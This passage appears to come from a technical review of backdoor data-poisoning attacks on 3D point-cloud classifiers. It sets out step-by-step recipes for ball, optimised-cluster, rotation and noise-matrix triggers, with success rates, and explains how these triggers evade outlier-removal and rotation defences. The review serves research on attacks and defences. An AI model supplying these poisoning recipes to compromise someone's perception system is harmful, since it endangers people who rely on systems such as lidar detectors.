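For an added object, *A* − *I* is zero, so the first term vanishes and the limit is the number of replaced points times *r*. Here *r* is not the radius of the ball.

Suppose the attacker replaces 10 of 1,024 points, about 1%, with points in a ball of radius 0.05 centred at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), in a cloud scaled to fit a cube of side 1. The farthest point the attacker could replace is at the opposite corner of the cube, 1.65 from the ball's centre. Adding the radius gives *r* = 1.70, so the total change is at most 17.0, or an average of 0.017 per point over the whole cloud. At the cap of 51 points, the limit is about five times as high.

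The trigger can be easy to see even under a low limit. Jittering every coordinate with random noise of standard deviation 0.01 would produce nearly the same total change, about 16, but would only blur the object slightly. The ball concentrates its change in one place, and *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) describes ball triggers as easy for people to notice.

Moving the ball closer to the object also lowers the limit less than expected, because the replaced points can be anywhere on the object. Even a ball in the middle of the cube might replace a point at a corner, up to 0.92 away.

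### Results for a ball in a fixed place

Li and colleagues call their attack PointPBA-I. "PBA" stands for poison-label backdoor attack, and the "I" for interaction, since the ball imitates a second object near the first. The attack has four steps:

1. Choose 5% of the whole training set at random from classes other than the target class.
2. In each chosen cloud, replace at most 5% of the points with a sphere of radius 0.05 centred at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05).
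3. Relabel these samples as the target class, which is "table" on ModelNet10, "toilet" on ModelNet40 and "lamp" on ShapeNetPart.
4. Let the victim train as usual, then add the same sphere to objects at test time.

The sphere just touches three faces of the cube that encloses the object, and its diameter is a tenth of the cube's side length.

The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three runs, with the poisoned model's clean accuracy in brackets.

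| Classifier | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.5% (89.3%) | 99.3% (85.4%) | 100% (98.4%) |
| PointNet++ | 97.5% (91.9%) | 98.6% (89.1%) | 99.1% (98.4%) |
| DGCNN | 100% (92.2%) | 100% (90.1%) | 99.5% (98.4%) |
| PointCNN | 97.8% (91.5%) | 97.0% (88.5%) | 97.5% (97.1%) |

The attack succeeded at least 97.0% of the time in every combination. Li and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by at most 2%, but the supporting table doesn't list the accuracy of unpoisoned models.

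The choice of target class made little difference. *PointBA* tested each of the ten ModelNet10 classes as the target, and the success rate on PointNet++ ranged from 95.8% for chairs to 98.5% for dressers. Bathtubs, the rarest class, still gave 96.6%. But ModelNet10 has 3,991 training objects, so a 5% poisoning rate puts about 200 false bathtubs alongside roughly 108 real ones. Anyone who inspected the objects labelled as bathtubs would see that most were something else. Clean-label attacks such as PointCBA, from the same paper, are meant to avoid this weakness.

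Li and colleagues also randomly scaled and shifted the ball's coordinates in each sample, so that its size and position varied. This had little effect on PointPBA-I. Rotation augmentation, which rotates the ball along with the object, reduced its success rate by less than 10%.

In PointPBA-I, the attacker applies the same function to training samples and test inputs, so the training samples presumably also contained balls of varying size and position. The test therefore shows that a network can learn a trigger whose position varies, but not that a trigger learned in one place will work in another.

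A hand-picked position may also be less reliable when the attacker can poison only a few samples. Xiang and colleagues tried 50 random positions with 15 poisoned chair samples, and some of the positions gave low attack success rates. Li and colleagues used far more poisoned samples, about 490 on ModelNet40.

The sources also disagree about how well statistical outlier removal (SOR), a preprocessing defense, works against the ball trigger. Li and colleagues report that SOR barely affects the ball at ordinary settings, but *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* says that SOR easily mitigates the attack.

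### Why the trigger is easy to learn

PointNet's per-point network receives only a point's coordinates, so it can learn a feature that is large in one corner of the cube and small everywhere else. Few objects have points in that corner. For example, the surface of a round object that fills the cube would be 0.23 away from the trigger sphere in *PointBA*.

Because PointNet keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points, a single point from the ball can then set the value for the whole object. If PointNet averaged the values instead, ten trigger points would carry less than 1% of the weight. The false labels in the training set train the network to associate this feature with the target class. This barely affects how it classifies clean objects, because the feature stays low for them.

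Experiments by Xiang and colleagues support this account. They took one poisoned training cloud from each of their 36 attacks, passed it through the matching poisoned PointNet and plotted the critical points, the ones that supply the maximum values. In all 36 clouds, the critical points included some of the added points.

They also varied the number of added points from 5 to 40, and the three attacks they tested kept success rates above 80%. With five added points, the success rate fell by about 3 percentage points, which matches the 3% chance that random subsampling removes all five. This suggests that one surviving point is often enough to activate the backdoor, as one would expect with max pooling. Li and colleagues likewise report that a single-point trigger produces results comparable to the ball's.

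The claim that the maximum makes the trigger easier to learn remains an inference. Xiang and colleagues call the selection of added points "decisive" for the misclassification, but they don't show which critical points a clean PointNet would select from the same clouds. Points outside an object's usual outline may well set some maxima in a clean network too. A direct test, which they did not run, would be to train two versions of PointNet on the same poisoned data, one with the maximum and one with averaging, and compare the attack's success rate on each.

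Taking a maximum is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because PointPBA-I reached 97.0% to 97.8% on PointCNN, which relies mainly on a learned weighting of neighbouring points instead. The attack may succeed partly because a classifier only has to output a label. Yang and colleagues studied backdoors in autoencoders, networks that compress a point cloud and then reconstruct it, and found that simply pairing triggered inputs with a target shape worked much less well. The object's remaining geometry tended to pull the reconstruction back towards the original shape. In a classifier, the trigger only needs to outweigh that geometry in the class scores.

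### One ball, several target classes

With PointPBA-I, the attacker has to choose the target class before training. Shan, Lian and Wang (2025) remove this restriction in *One-to-N Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Spherical Trigger*, with a method they later named STONE. The attacker assigns a different ball position to each of several target classes and picks the class at test time by choosing where to put the ball. The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers, where the intensity or pattern of one trigger selects the class.

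Shan and colleagues claim the first backdoor attack on point clouds that can target many classes, but MorphNet could already produce triggers for many target classes in 2021. The claim holds at best in the narrower form given in the later version of Shan and colleagues' paper, which limits it to attackers who use false labels and don't know the victim's model.

Every ball has a radius of 0.05 and contains 1% of the cloud's points, about 10 out of 1,024. Also encoding the class in the radius was considered but rejected because larger balls are easier to notice. In a second design, the trigger for each class is a pair of balls.

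To keep the triggers apart, the attacker places them one at a time:

1. Put the first ball at (0.95, 0.95, 0.95).
2. For every remaining candidate position, find the distance to the nearest ball already placed.
3. Choose the candidate for which this distance is greatest, and repeat until every class has a ball.

For four classes, the second ball goes in the opposite corner of the cube, at 0.05 on each axis, and the other two go halfway up the two remaining vertical edges. The closest two balls are then 1.01 apart. The procedure is quick but doesn't find the best arrangement. Putting the second ball directly opposite the first rules out using four alternate corners of the cube, which would be 1.27 apart.

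### What the theory claims and assumes

Shan and colleagues support the design with neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates a very wide network by a weighted vote among its training samples. The more similar a training sample is to the input, the more its label counts. They write the probability of target class *t* for an input *X*, in slightly different notation, as

$$p_t(X)=\frac{s_t+s_p}{s_c+s_p}$$

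Here *s<sub>c</sub>* is the input's total similarity to all clean training samples, *s<sub>t</sub>* is its similarity to the clean samples of class *t*, and *s<sub>p</sub>* is its similarity to the poisoned samples labelled *t*. If these are 100, 10 and 300 when the ball is in its training position, the probability is 310/400, or 77.5%. If moving the ball reduces *s<sub>p</sub>* to 30, the probability falls to 40/130, or 31%, and if *s<sub>p</sub>* falls to zero, the probability is 10%.

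Their first lemma is that the probability is lower when the ball is in a separate region from the one used in training. Their second is that it tends to fall as the distance *d* from the training position grows, because *s<sub>p</sub>* shrinks by a factor of exp(−*γL*²*d*²), where *γ* and *L* are constants.

Shan and colleagues simplify their proofs by replacing the network's true measure of similarity with a standard bell-shaped function. They also assume that all classes are about equally common, which is far from true of ModelNet10, and that the ball is too small for its position to affect the input's similarity to clean samples.

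The assumption about *L* causes a more serious problem. *L* limits how quickly the network's internal features can change as the ball moves, so similarity falls *no faster* than the formula gives, but the second lemma requires it to fall at least roughly that fast. Even a network unaffected by the ball's position would satisfy the assumption. The proof also simplifies the formula as if all the poisoned samples had the same target class, so it doesn't model competition between triggers. The case for STONE therefore depends on the experiments.

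### What the experiments found

To test the effect of distance, Shan and colleagues trained a PointNet on ModelNet10 with 2% of the whole set poisoned and the ball at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The attack succeeded almost every time with the ball there. When they moved the ball along the cube's diagonal, the success rate fell to about 5% at a reported distance of 0.26.

This result also gives partial evidence of how a clean model responds to the trigger, which *PointBA* doesn't report in its main text. If a ball of this size could push objects into the target class from any position, the success rate would have stayed high.

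The exact distance is uncertain because the reported coordinates and distances don't match. The position listed with 0.26 is (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), which is actually 0.35 from the training position, and the other entries have the same kind of mismatch. Both figures are well below the spacing of 1.01 between the four triggers. Distance may not be the only cause of the fall, because moving the ball along the diagonal also takes it into the middle of the object, where the object's own points may hide it.

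In the main experiment, Shan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the whole training set and divided the poisoned samples among four target classes. On ModelNet40, this gives about 98 samples, or 24 to 25 per class. The table shows the average success rate over the four classes, first for one ball and then for two. Unlike the rate in *PointBA*, this rate includes only objects from outside the target class.

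| Dataset | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 94.4% / 99.4% | 95.6% / 99.6% | 97.5% / 99.6% |
| ModelNet10 | 95.6% / 100% | 95.6% / 99.8% | 98.5% / 99.9% |
| ShapeNetPart | 99.1% / 99.8% | 96.1% / 99.3% | 98.5% / 99.9% |

The lowest result for any single class was 90.5%, on ModelNet40 with PointNet and one ball. With PointNet and a total poisoning rate of 0.3%, or about seven samples per class on ModelNet40, the average was above 50% in the hardest setting and up to 90% in others. It approached 100% at total rates of 3% to 4%. When 1% of the set was poisoned for each class instead, the average stayed at 99.4% or higher for one to four classes.

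Shan and colleagues attribute the advantage of two balls over one to the richer spatial pattern. But a pair also contains twice as many points, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations. Their method never uses the same ball position for two classes, so either ball alone would be enough to identify the class. The extra points certainly help against one form of SOR, which deletes the ten most isolated points, so it can remove a whole ten-point ball but only half of a pair.

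Their method of choosing the final model slightly favours the attack. They kept the version with the highest sum of clean accuracy and success rate, but a victim who doesn't know about the trigger could only choose by accuracy. For one ball on ModelNet10, they report that choosing by accuracy alone would have lowered the success rate from 95.6% to 94.2% and raised clean accuracy from 90.9% to 93.3%. The attack's success rate therefore barely depends on this choice, and the attack reduces clean accuracy less than the main results suggest.

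Some of the figures need checking. The four success rates for one ball on DGCNN on ModelNet10 match those on ShapeNetPart to one decimal place. In the experiment with one to four classes, the clean accuracies for one ball also match those for two balls on all three datasets for one, two and three classes, although the models trained on different poisoned data. Copying errors are the most likely explanation. Their unpoisoned PointNet scores 87.9% on ModelNet40. Li and colleagues used very similar training settings and their poisoned PointNet scored 85.4%, so PointPBA-I may have reduced accuracy by slightly more than the 2% they state.

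Shan and colleagues tested no more than four target classes, and how many one model could support is an open question. A grid with a spacing of 0.3 would fit 64 ball positions into the cube, more than the 40 classes of ModelNet40, but many would fall inside the objects. At 1% of the training set per class, the attacker would also have to poison 40% of the data to target all 40 classes.

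## Optimised placement of added points

Xiang and colleagues compute the position of their added points instead of picking it by hand. Later papers such as *iBA* (2024) call this attack PCBA, which is also the name of Xiang and colleagues' code repository. It suits a data donor, who contributes a few samples without seeing the victim's clean data or architecture, and it has five steps:

1. Train a surrogate classifier on a small private dataset.
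2. Use the surrogate to find one position, as close as possible to objects of the source class, where an added point raises the probability of the target class by a set amount.
3. Take a few source-class objects and add a small cluster at that position to each, with roughly the same density as the object's own points.
4. Label these objects as the target class and donate them.
5. After the victim has trained on the data, add a similar cluster at the same position to any source-class object.

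The attack adds points because an added cluster can be nearly the same in every cloud. Deleting or moving points depends on which points an object already has, so those changes are hard to repeat across clouds. A real object in the scene can also supply the added points.

### Finding the position

The position has to satisfy two demands that conflict. The victim's network must learn the trigger easily, but the cluster must sit close enough to the object for one bounding box to contain both. Xiang and colleagues turn this into a constrained problem:

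$$\min_{c\in\mathbb{R}^3}\ \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X\in D_s} d(c,X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X\in D_s} p\big(t\mid X\cup\{c\}\big)\ \ge\ \epsilon_0+\epsilon$$

The attacker looks for the position *c* nearest to the source objects that raises the average target-class probability by the required increase *ε*. *D<sub>s</sub>* is the attacker's set of source-class objects, and *d*(*c*, *X*) is the distance from *c* to the nearest point of object *X*. The surrogate assigns probability *p* to target class *t* after the attacker adds a single point at *c* to the object, and *ε*₀ is the average of that probability before the point is added.

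The required increase, *ε*, is 0.02 in the main experiments. If the surrogate gives chairs an average "toilet" probability of 0.001, the added point only has to raise it to 0.021, and the surrogate will still classify nearly all the chairs correctly. Xiang and colleagues kept *ε* small because a single shared position has a limited effect on a whole class. If *ε* is even moderately large, the only positions that qualify may be far from the objects.

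The surrogate and the victim learn from similar data, so a position for the added points that makes the surrogate slightly more likely to classify a chair as a toilet should do the same for the victim. Xiang and colleagues expect the victim to learn the false label "toilet" more easily when it trains on such a chair.

To solve the problem, they search by gradient descent on a combined score:

$$J(c,\lambda)=\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X\in D_s}\Big[\lambda\, d(c,X)-\log p\big(t\mid X\cup\{c\}\big)\Big]$$

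The weight *λ* sets how much closeness to the objects counts. It starts near zero (10⁻⁵, for example), so at first the point moves to where the target probability is high. After each step, the algorithm checks the constraint. If the point meets it, the algorithm records the position if it is the closest so far and multiplies *λ* by 1.5, which pulls the point towards the objects. If the point fails the constraint, the algorithm divides *λ* by 1.5. Each search takes 3,000 steps. Xiang and colleagues ran ten searches from random starting points and kept the best result.

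### Matching the density

The second optimisation protects the cluster from filters that delete points with unusual spacing. For every point in the host object, the attacker computes the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours, written *S*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *k*), and takes the median over the object:

$$D(X)=\operatorname*{median}_{i}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_j\in S(x_i,k)}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

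If the cluster consists of random points *u<sub>i</sub>* on a sphere, the attacker then chooses the radius *r* that brings the spacing on the sphere closest to this median:

$$\min_{r>0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname*{median}_{i}\left|\,D(X)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{u_j\in S(u_i,k)}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert\,\right|\right]$$

The expectation 𝔼 averages over random placements of the points, and a simple grid search finds *r*. Xiang and colleagues used *k* = 4. For 32 random points on a sphere, the average distance to the four nearest neighbours is roughly half the radius. A chair with a median spacing of 0.04 would therefore receive a sphere of radius about 0.08, and halving the spacing would halve the radius.

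Random subsampling thins the object and the cluster by the same proportion, so their densities still match. Xiang and colleagues argue that a physical trigger needs no density adjustment, because the sensor scans the ball and the object beside it at the same rate.

### Thirty-six attacks

The experiments cover nine pairs of source and target classes. Seven come from ModelNet40: chair to toilet, vase to curtain, laptop to chair, night stand to table, sofa to monitor, cone to lamp, and airplane to wardrobe. The other two are human to vehicle and vehicle to human on KITTI. Each pair has one optimised position, at which the researchers placed four kinds of cluster:

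- a regular grid of 32 points on a sphere of radius 0.04, with no density matching;
- 32 random points on a sphere of matched density;
- 32 random points inside a ball of matched density;
- random points on half a sphere, facing a random direction, also of matched density.

The experiments covered 36 attacks. The attacker held 1,000 ModelNet40 objects and 200 KITTI objects, and trained a surrogate PointNet on each set. The trainer held 8,843 clean objects for ModelNet40 and 1,800 for KITTI. The attacker contributed 15 poisoned samples for ModelNet40, about 0.17% of the whole training set, and 30 for KITTI, about 1.6%.

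Xiang and colleagues tested every attack on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, and all 108 success rates were at least 87%. For each combination of architecture and cluster type, the average success rate was between 93.2% and 96.9% on ModelNet40 and between 88.6% and 96.7% on KITTI. Clean accuracy was never more than 1.3 percentage points lower than when the same architecture was trained without poisoned samples. They varied the number of poisoned samples for three class pairs, and eight samples were enough for a success rate above 80% on each pair.

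The positions optimised on a PointNet surrogate worked about as well on the other two architectures. Both descend from PointNet and also use max pooling, so this is a fairly weak test of whether the attack works when the attacker doesn't know the architecture.

The half spheres are relevant to physical attacks because a lidar records only the side of a ball that faces it. They averaged 93.7% to 96.0% on ModelNet40, so leaving out half the ball lowered the average only slightly. The points were still generated, and because the direction was random, the visible half did not always face a plausible scanner.

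Subsampling also had little effect, although it leaves only about 16 of the 32 added points. Even with five added points, the chance of losing all of them is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

### What the optimised position buys

To test whether optimising the position helped, Xiang and colleagues repeated the chair-to-toilet attack with the regular sphere at 50 random positions. They scaled each position to match the optimised one's average distance to the chairs, so only the direction varied. The best random position reached 91.0% on PointNet, compared with 94.0% for the optimised position. Most of the others did clearly worse, and some failed.

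The optimised position beat the best of the 50 random positions by three percentage points. That is probably only three chairs, since every success rate for chairs is a whole percentage, which fits a test set of 100. If the optimised position were no better than a random draw, it would have only a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of beating all 50. The search therefore probably helps, mostly by avoiding bad positions, which would be useful to a donor who gets no feedback from the victim.

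The attacker might get the same protection with less computation by picking several random positions, poisoning part of the private dataset with each, training a small classifier on each poisoned version and keeping the position that works best. Xiang and colleagues did not try this. Their comparison also covers only one class pair, one cluster type and one architecture, which is the same as the surrogate's.

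A second experiment varied the required increase *ε* from 0.005 to 0.2, using random points inside a ball. The success rate was 89% at the lowest value and generally rose with *ε*. Xiang and colleagues take this as support for their idea that pushing a sample towards the target class makes the backdoor easier to learn. But a higher *ε* also moves the cluster further from the chair, where it may stand out more. The test with random positions is better evidence because it holds the distance fixed.

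The fixed ball in *PointBA* succeeded at least 97.0% of the time in the paper's main experiments, but the two attacks differ in too many ways to tell whether optimisation makes things worse. At their 5% poisoning rate, Li and colleagues use roughly 33 times as many poisoned ModelNet40 objects as the 15 here. They attack all classes, so their network has to learn a more general rule, but it has far more examples to learn from. Their ball can also supply up to 51 of the points that the network receives, compared with about 16 here. Determining whether the fixed or optimised position is better would require testing both at the same poisoning rate, on the same class pair and with the same preprocessing.

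Shan and colleagues' experiment on balls with several target classes is closer in scale, with about 25 poisoned samples per target class. Their hand-placed balls did about as well on PointNet as the optimised clusters. However, those balls sat at the corners and edges of the cube around the object, where few objects have points. Xiang and colleagues require the cluster to stay near the object, where a poorly chosen position is probably a bigger risk. Zhang and colleagues' results with roof-mounted triggers are consistent with this, since triggers at an optimised spot hid more cars from the detector than triggers at a random spot on the same roof.

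### Test-time evasion in the same setting

An attacker with a surrogate could skip the poisoning and try to fool the victim directly. Xiang and colleagues tried this with 32 optimised points per object against victims trained on clean data, and it usually failed. Averaged over the nine class pairs, it succeeded 28.4% of the time on PointNet, 17.7% on DGCNN and 9.1% on PointNet++. The highest success rate for any pair was 45.5%, for getting PointNet to classify cones as lamps.

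The three success rates for cones match 5, 2 and 3 out of 11, whereas the backdoor results for cones are all multiples of 5%, as one would expect from 20 test objects. The researchers may have counted only the cones that had already fooled the surrogate, in which case the share of all cones that fooled the victim was lower than the reported rates.

The comparison is uneven because the evasion attacker has no influence over the training data. Better evasion methods also exist. Xiang and colleagues cite a 2020 method designed to transfer between classifiers, but its success rate stayed below 65% even though the attacker used the victim's own training set.

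The way the attacker chooses the position suggests that the backdoor trigger alone would probably fool few clean classifiers. The search looks for the nearest position that meets the constraint, so it should usually stop where an added point raises the average target probability of the surrogate, a clean PointNet, by little more than 0.02. However, the constraint covers only one added point, and the trigger has up to 32, so the full trigger could have a larger effect.

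### Why outlier removal gives conflicting results

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) is the obvious defence against added points. Three groups tested different filters of this kind on different triggers, and their results seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues found that SOR had almost no effect on their ball trigger at ordinary settings. Xiang and colleagues found that a similar filter, which they call an anomaly detector, disabled most of their unmatched clusters on ModelNet40 but hardly affected the matched ones. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) report that filtering cut the success rate of a ball trigger from 100% to 17.2%.

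| | Li and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Up to 51 of 1,024 points | Up to 32 points added to 2,048 | About 10 of 1,024 points |
| Poisoning rate (whole set) | 5% | 0.17% on ModelNet40 | 10% |
| Neighbours counted (*k*) | 2, later up to 20 | 2 | 30 |
| Points removed | Too isolated | Too isolated or too crowded | The 100 most isolated |
| When the filter ran | Not stated in the main text | At test time | During training |

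Li and colleagues took their settings from DUP-Net, a defence against evasion. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), DUP-Net deletes a point if its average distance to its *k* = 2 nearest neighbours exceeds the mean by more than 1.1 standard deviations. A ball of several dozen points easily passes this filter because each point's two nearest neighbours are also in the ball. Li and colleagues saw a drop of about 8% only when *k* reached 20.

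Xiang and colleagues cite the same defence but also remove points whose neighbours are unusually close. This second cut-off probably explains why their unmatched sphere failed. The table gives average success rates on PointNet without and with the filter.

| Cluster | ModelNet40 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sphere, unmatched | 94.0% → 31.0% | 92.8% → 92.5% |
| Random sphere, matched | 96.0% → 93.6% | 93.4% → 92.5% |
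| Random ball, matched | 94.9% → 93.5% | 94.0% → 94.9% |
| Half sphere, matched | 96.0% → 86.6% | 91.2% → 91.5% |

For single class pairs on ModelNet40, the unmatched sphere ranged from 2% to 63%, while every matched cluster reached at least 81% on both datasets. Results were nearly the same for PointNet++ and DGCNN.

The differences between classes suggest that crowding was the problem. Sofas have a large surface, so their points lie far apart. A sphere of radius 0.04 is very dense by comparison, and its success rate on sofas fell to 2%. Airplanes have less surface and more closely packed points, and the same sphere's success rate on them was still 63%. On KITTI, the filter barely affected the unmatched sphere. Point spacing in real scans is uneven, and the resulting large standard deviation pushes the filter's lower cut-off towards zero. With a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.05,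 for example, the filter would remove only points with neighbours less than 0.005 away.

The number of added points also matters. With *k* = 2, a cluster needs at least three surviving points to pass the filter, or each point must have a neighbour on the object. If the attacker adds five points and subsampling removes each with probability one half, the chance that fewer than three remain is 0.5⁵ × (1 + 5 + 10), or 50%. Xiang and colleagues observed a drop of about that size. With 15 added points, the chance falls to about 0.4%, and all three attacks they tested kept success rates above 80% under the filter.

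Gao and colleagues made this problem much worse for the attacker. Their ball has about ten points and their filter counts 30 neighbours, so at least 21 neighbours of every ball point must lie on the object. If the other nine ball points are 0.06 away on average and the 21 object points are 0.30 away, the average distance is 0.228. If the filter counted only two neighbours (*k* = 2), the average would be at most 0.06. The filter also deletes exactly 100 points from every cloud, more than enough to include the whole ball.

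A filter during training can stop the network from learning the trigger at all. A filter at test time removes the trigger from the input, but the backdoor stays in the network and will work again if someone turns the filter off or a trigger gets past it. *CloudFort* (2024) notes that the same group later proposed a reverse-engineering detector to find such backdoors in trained models.

The relabelled objects remain in the training set, however. When Gao and colleagues filtered the ball-poisoned ModelNet10 data, the clean accuracy of PointNet++ dropped from 93.2% to 84.4%. This probably happened because deleting the balls left about 400 ordinary objects labelled "table" beside roughly 390 real tables. Without the trigger, the network can no longer separate the false tables from the real ones, so it learns to distinguish tables from other objects less accurately. Filtering alone was probably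 not the cause, since it lowered accuracy by only 1.0 and 0.3 percentage points on data poisoned with two triggers that it does not remove.

Part of the remaining 17.2% may also come from mislabelling, because a network trained on so many false tables will call some ordinary objects tables without any trigger. Gao and colleagues do not report how often the filtered model assigned clean objects to the target class, a rate that would help separate this effect from the trigger's.

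Their other tests with this ball support the same conclusion. When they added the upsampling network from DUP-Net, which fills in points after the filter, the attack success rate was 14.4%. Combining SOR with small random rotations gave rates between 6.1% and 29.6% across four architectures and three datasets. Random subsampling alone left the rate at 100%.

Gao and colleagues go further and conclude that triggers made of added points cannot survive SOR. They tested only a hand-placed ball without density matching, although they cite both Xiang and colleagues and Li and colleagues for this trigger. In *STONE* (2025), the later version of their paper, Shan and colleagues likewise rank SOR among the most effective defences applied before training and consider it particularly good against added points.

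None of the three experiments in the first table applies the strict filter to a density-matched cluster. The filter would probably remove such a cluster. Xiang and colleagues match the spacing over four neighbours, and about 16 points remain after subsampling, so with *k* = 30 at least 15 of each point's nearest neighbours would be on the object. An attacker who expected such a filter could add more points or move the cluster closer to the object, but the trigger would then be more conspicuous or the network would learn it less reliably.

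## Rotations and smooth deformations as triggers

An attacker can create a trigger by rotating an object or bending it slightly. This moves existing points without adding any, so outlier removal offers little protection. In *PointBA*, Li and colleagues tested a 10° rotation about the vertical axis and called the attack PointPBA-O, where the "O" stands for orientation.

### A 10° turn

In the paper's general trigger formula, the attacker only multiplies the cloud by a rotation matrix and replaces no points. A 10° rotation about the vertical axis moves a point at distance *ρ* from the axis by 2*ρ* sin 5°, or about 0.17*ρ*. Rotation preserves the distances between points, so statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes the same points whether or not the attacker has rotated the object.

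A rotation only works as a trigger if the clean training objects share an orientation, as they do in ModelNet40. A chair rotated by 10° is unusual there, so the network can learn to associate the rotation with the target class. If the training chairs faced every direction, the same chair would look ordinary. Li and colleagues note that 3D datasets usually align their objects or record each object's orientation.

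The rest of the attack matches the one with the ball, including the false labels and the 5% poisoning rate. The table gives the attack success rate, with the poisoned model's clean accuracy in brackets.

| Classifier | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 95.5% (90.3%) | 93.2% (85.9%) | 99.6% (98.8%) |
| PointNet++ | 95.2% (91.6%) | 94.7% (89.8%) | 94.5% (98.4%) |
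| DGCNN | 94.8% (92.8%) | 97.5% (89.1%) | 99.9% (97.7%) |
| PointCNN | 95.8% (91.5%) | 93.1% (88.7%) | 100% (98.7%) |

The rates run from 93.1% to 100%, slightly below the ball's in most cases. Small differences mean little here, because Li and colleagues got different rates for the same setup. With "table" as the target class on PointNet++ and ModelNet10, the rate was 95.2% in the main experiment and 98.8% when they tried every class as the target.

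They also tested six rotation angles up to 40°. The attack success rate was 27.9% at the smallest angle, 86.9% at the next, and between 92.1% and 93.6% at the other four. They report that about 5° is enough. A much smaller rotation is probably hard to distinguish from ordinary differences in how the 3D models are aligned. Rotations about the other two axes worked about as well.

A rotation is the easiest of these triggers to produce physically, since the attacker only has to place an object at an angle, but other people can do the same by accident. Cars on a street face every direction, so a rotation about the vertical axis would not stand out, but a tilt would. Li and colleagues give the example of a slightly tilted car that the model classifies as a plant. A car on a steep ramp might activate that backdoor without any attacker.

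### Why rotation augmentation defeats it

Random jitter and scaling during training lowered the success rate of PointPBA-O by less than 5%. Random rotation defeated the attack, but only when it used the same axis as the trigger. Gao and colleagues, in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, measured how the range of angles matters. They kept the 10° trigger and turned each training object by a random angle from one of three ranges:

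| Range of random angles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0–10° | 97.5% |
| 0–20° | 11.7% |
| 0–360° | 3.4% |

The victim applies the random turn to every training sample, including the poisoned ones, which the attacker has already turned by 10°. If the random turn is between 0° and 10°, clean objects end up between 0° and 10° and poisoned ones between 10° and 20°. The two groups barely overlap, so the angle still distinguishes them.

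With a range of 0–20°, clean objects span 0° to 20° and poisoned ones span 10° to 30°, so the network trains on both kinds between 10° and 20°. If the attacker has poisoned 10% of the set, clean objects outnumber poisoned ones in that band by nine to one, so the network does better by ignoring the angle and predicting the object's true class. With a range of 0–360°, clean and poisoned objects span the same angles.

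This explanation fits the two low rates better than the high one. A test object turned by exactly 10° lies on the border between the two groups in the first case, so one would expect a rate below 97.5%. The explanation also suggests that augmentation over 0–20° leaves part of the backdoor in place. Only poisoned samples lie between 20° and 30°, so an attacker who turned the test object by 25° might still succeed, though Gao and colleagues did not test this.

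A victim who used PointNet's original augmentation, which rotates objects over the full circle, would therefore have disabled PointPBA-O without knowing about the attack. The success rates of 93% to 100% apply only to victims who skip this augmentation. The attacker could respond by tilting the object instead.

### Adding noise to the rotation

Fan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Be Careful with Rotation*, distort the object as well as turning it. They designed their trigger, NRBdoor, for both point clouds and meshes, which represent a surface as connected flat faces. The attacker multiplies every point by a matrix *R<sub>n</sub>* = *I* + *N*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *N* is a small amount of noise. The search for *N* has four steps:

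1. Fix a noise level *γ*, the sum of the entries of *N*, and divide it into units of 0.1.
2. Scatter the units over the nine entries of *N*, favouring those off the diagonal, and repeat until there are 20 candidates.
3. Pick a candidate at random, apply it to 5% of the training set, relabel those samples, train the victim's architecture briefly and measure the success rate.
4. Repeat the third step five times and keep the candidate with the best score.

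The search excludes the diagonal because changes there only stretch the object along an axis, and Fan and colleagues expect networks to be insensitive to scaling. An entry off the diagonal can make the object lean. If the only non-zero entry of *N* is 0.3, in the row for *x* and the column for *z*, the point (0.2, 0, 0.5) moves to (0.35, 0, 0.5), and points higher up move further sideways.

No rotation can undo such a lean. The matrix in this example stretches the object by 16% in one slanted direction and shrinks it by 14% in another, and rotating the object changes neither. Rotation augmentation should therefore have less effect on NRBdoor than on a trigger that only rotates the object. Fan and colleagues do report a loss of only about 5% under random rotation, on PointNet and on a mesh network. But they don't give the range of angles, and the results of Gao and colleagues show that the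 range can matter a lot.

On ModelNet40, NRBdoor succeeded more than 93% of the time against PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. PointNet's clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2%, which the model's owner might notice. The other two networks each lost less than one percentage point.

The search scores candidates by training the victim's own architecture, so besides access to the training data, the attacker must know that architecture or rely on a surrogate. It also measures success on the same test set used for the reported results, which favours the attack. It scores at most five of the 20 candidates, so it is closer to picking the best of a few random draws than to optimisation. Even so, a single draw reached 85% success on a mesh network, compared with 100% after five.

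Fan and colleagues argue that the noise is natural because rotations estimated from sensor data contain errors. This is only partly convincing, because one standard method they cite, singular value decomposition, returns a true rotation even when the angle is wrong, so it would not make an object lean. Their noise measure also doesn't establish how visible the trigger is, because it adds up positive and negative changes, which can cancel. A plain 10° turn scores −0.03, lower than an unchanged object would.

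The results on meshes were strong, at 97% to 100% on two of three datasets. On the third, smaller dataset, the rates were 87% to 99%, but only with noise levels that visibly distorted the shapes.

Fan and colleagues tried ten plain rotations on MeshCNN to show that noise is necessary, and these succeeded only 8.3% of the time on average. This doesn't show that point-cloud classifiers need the noise, because MeshCNN describes each edge by angles and length ratios, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The lowest of the ten rates, 4.55%, equals one class's share of the 22-class test set, which is the rate to expect if only real members of the target class counted as successes.

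### Bending the object with IRBA

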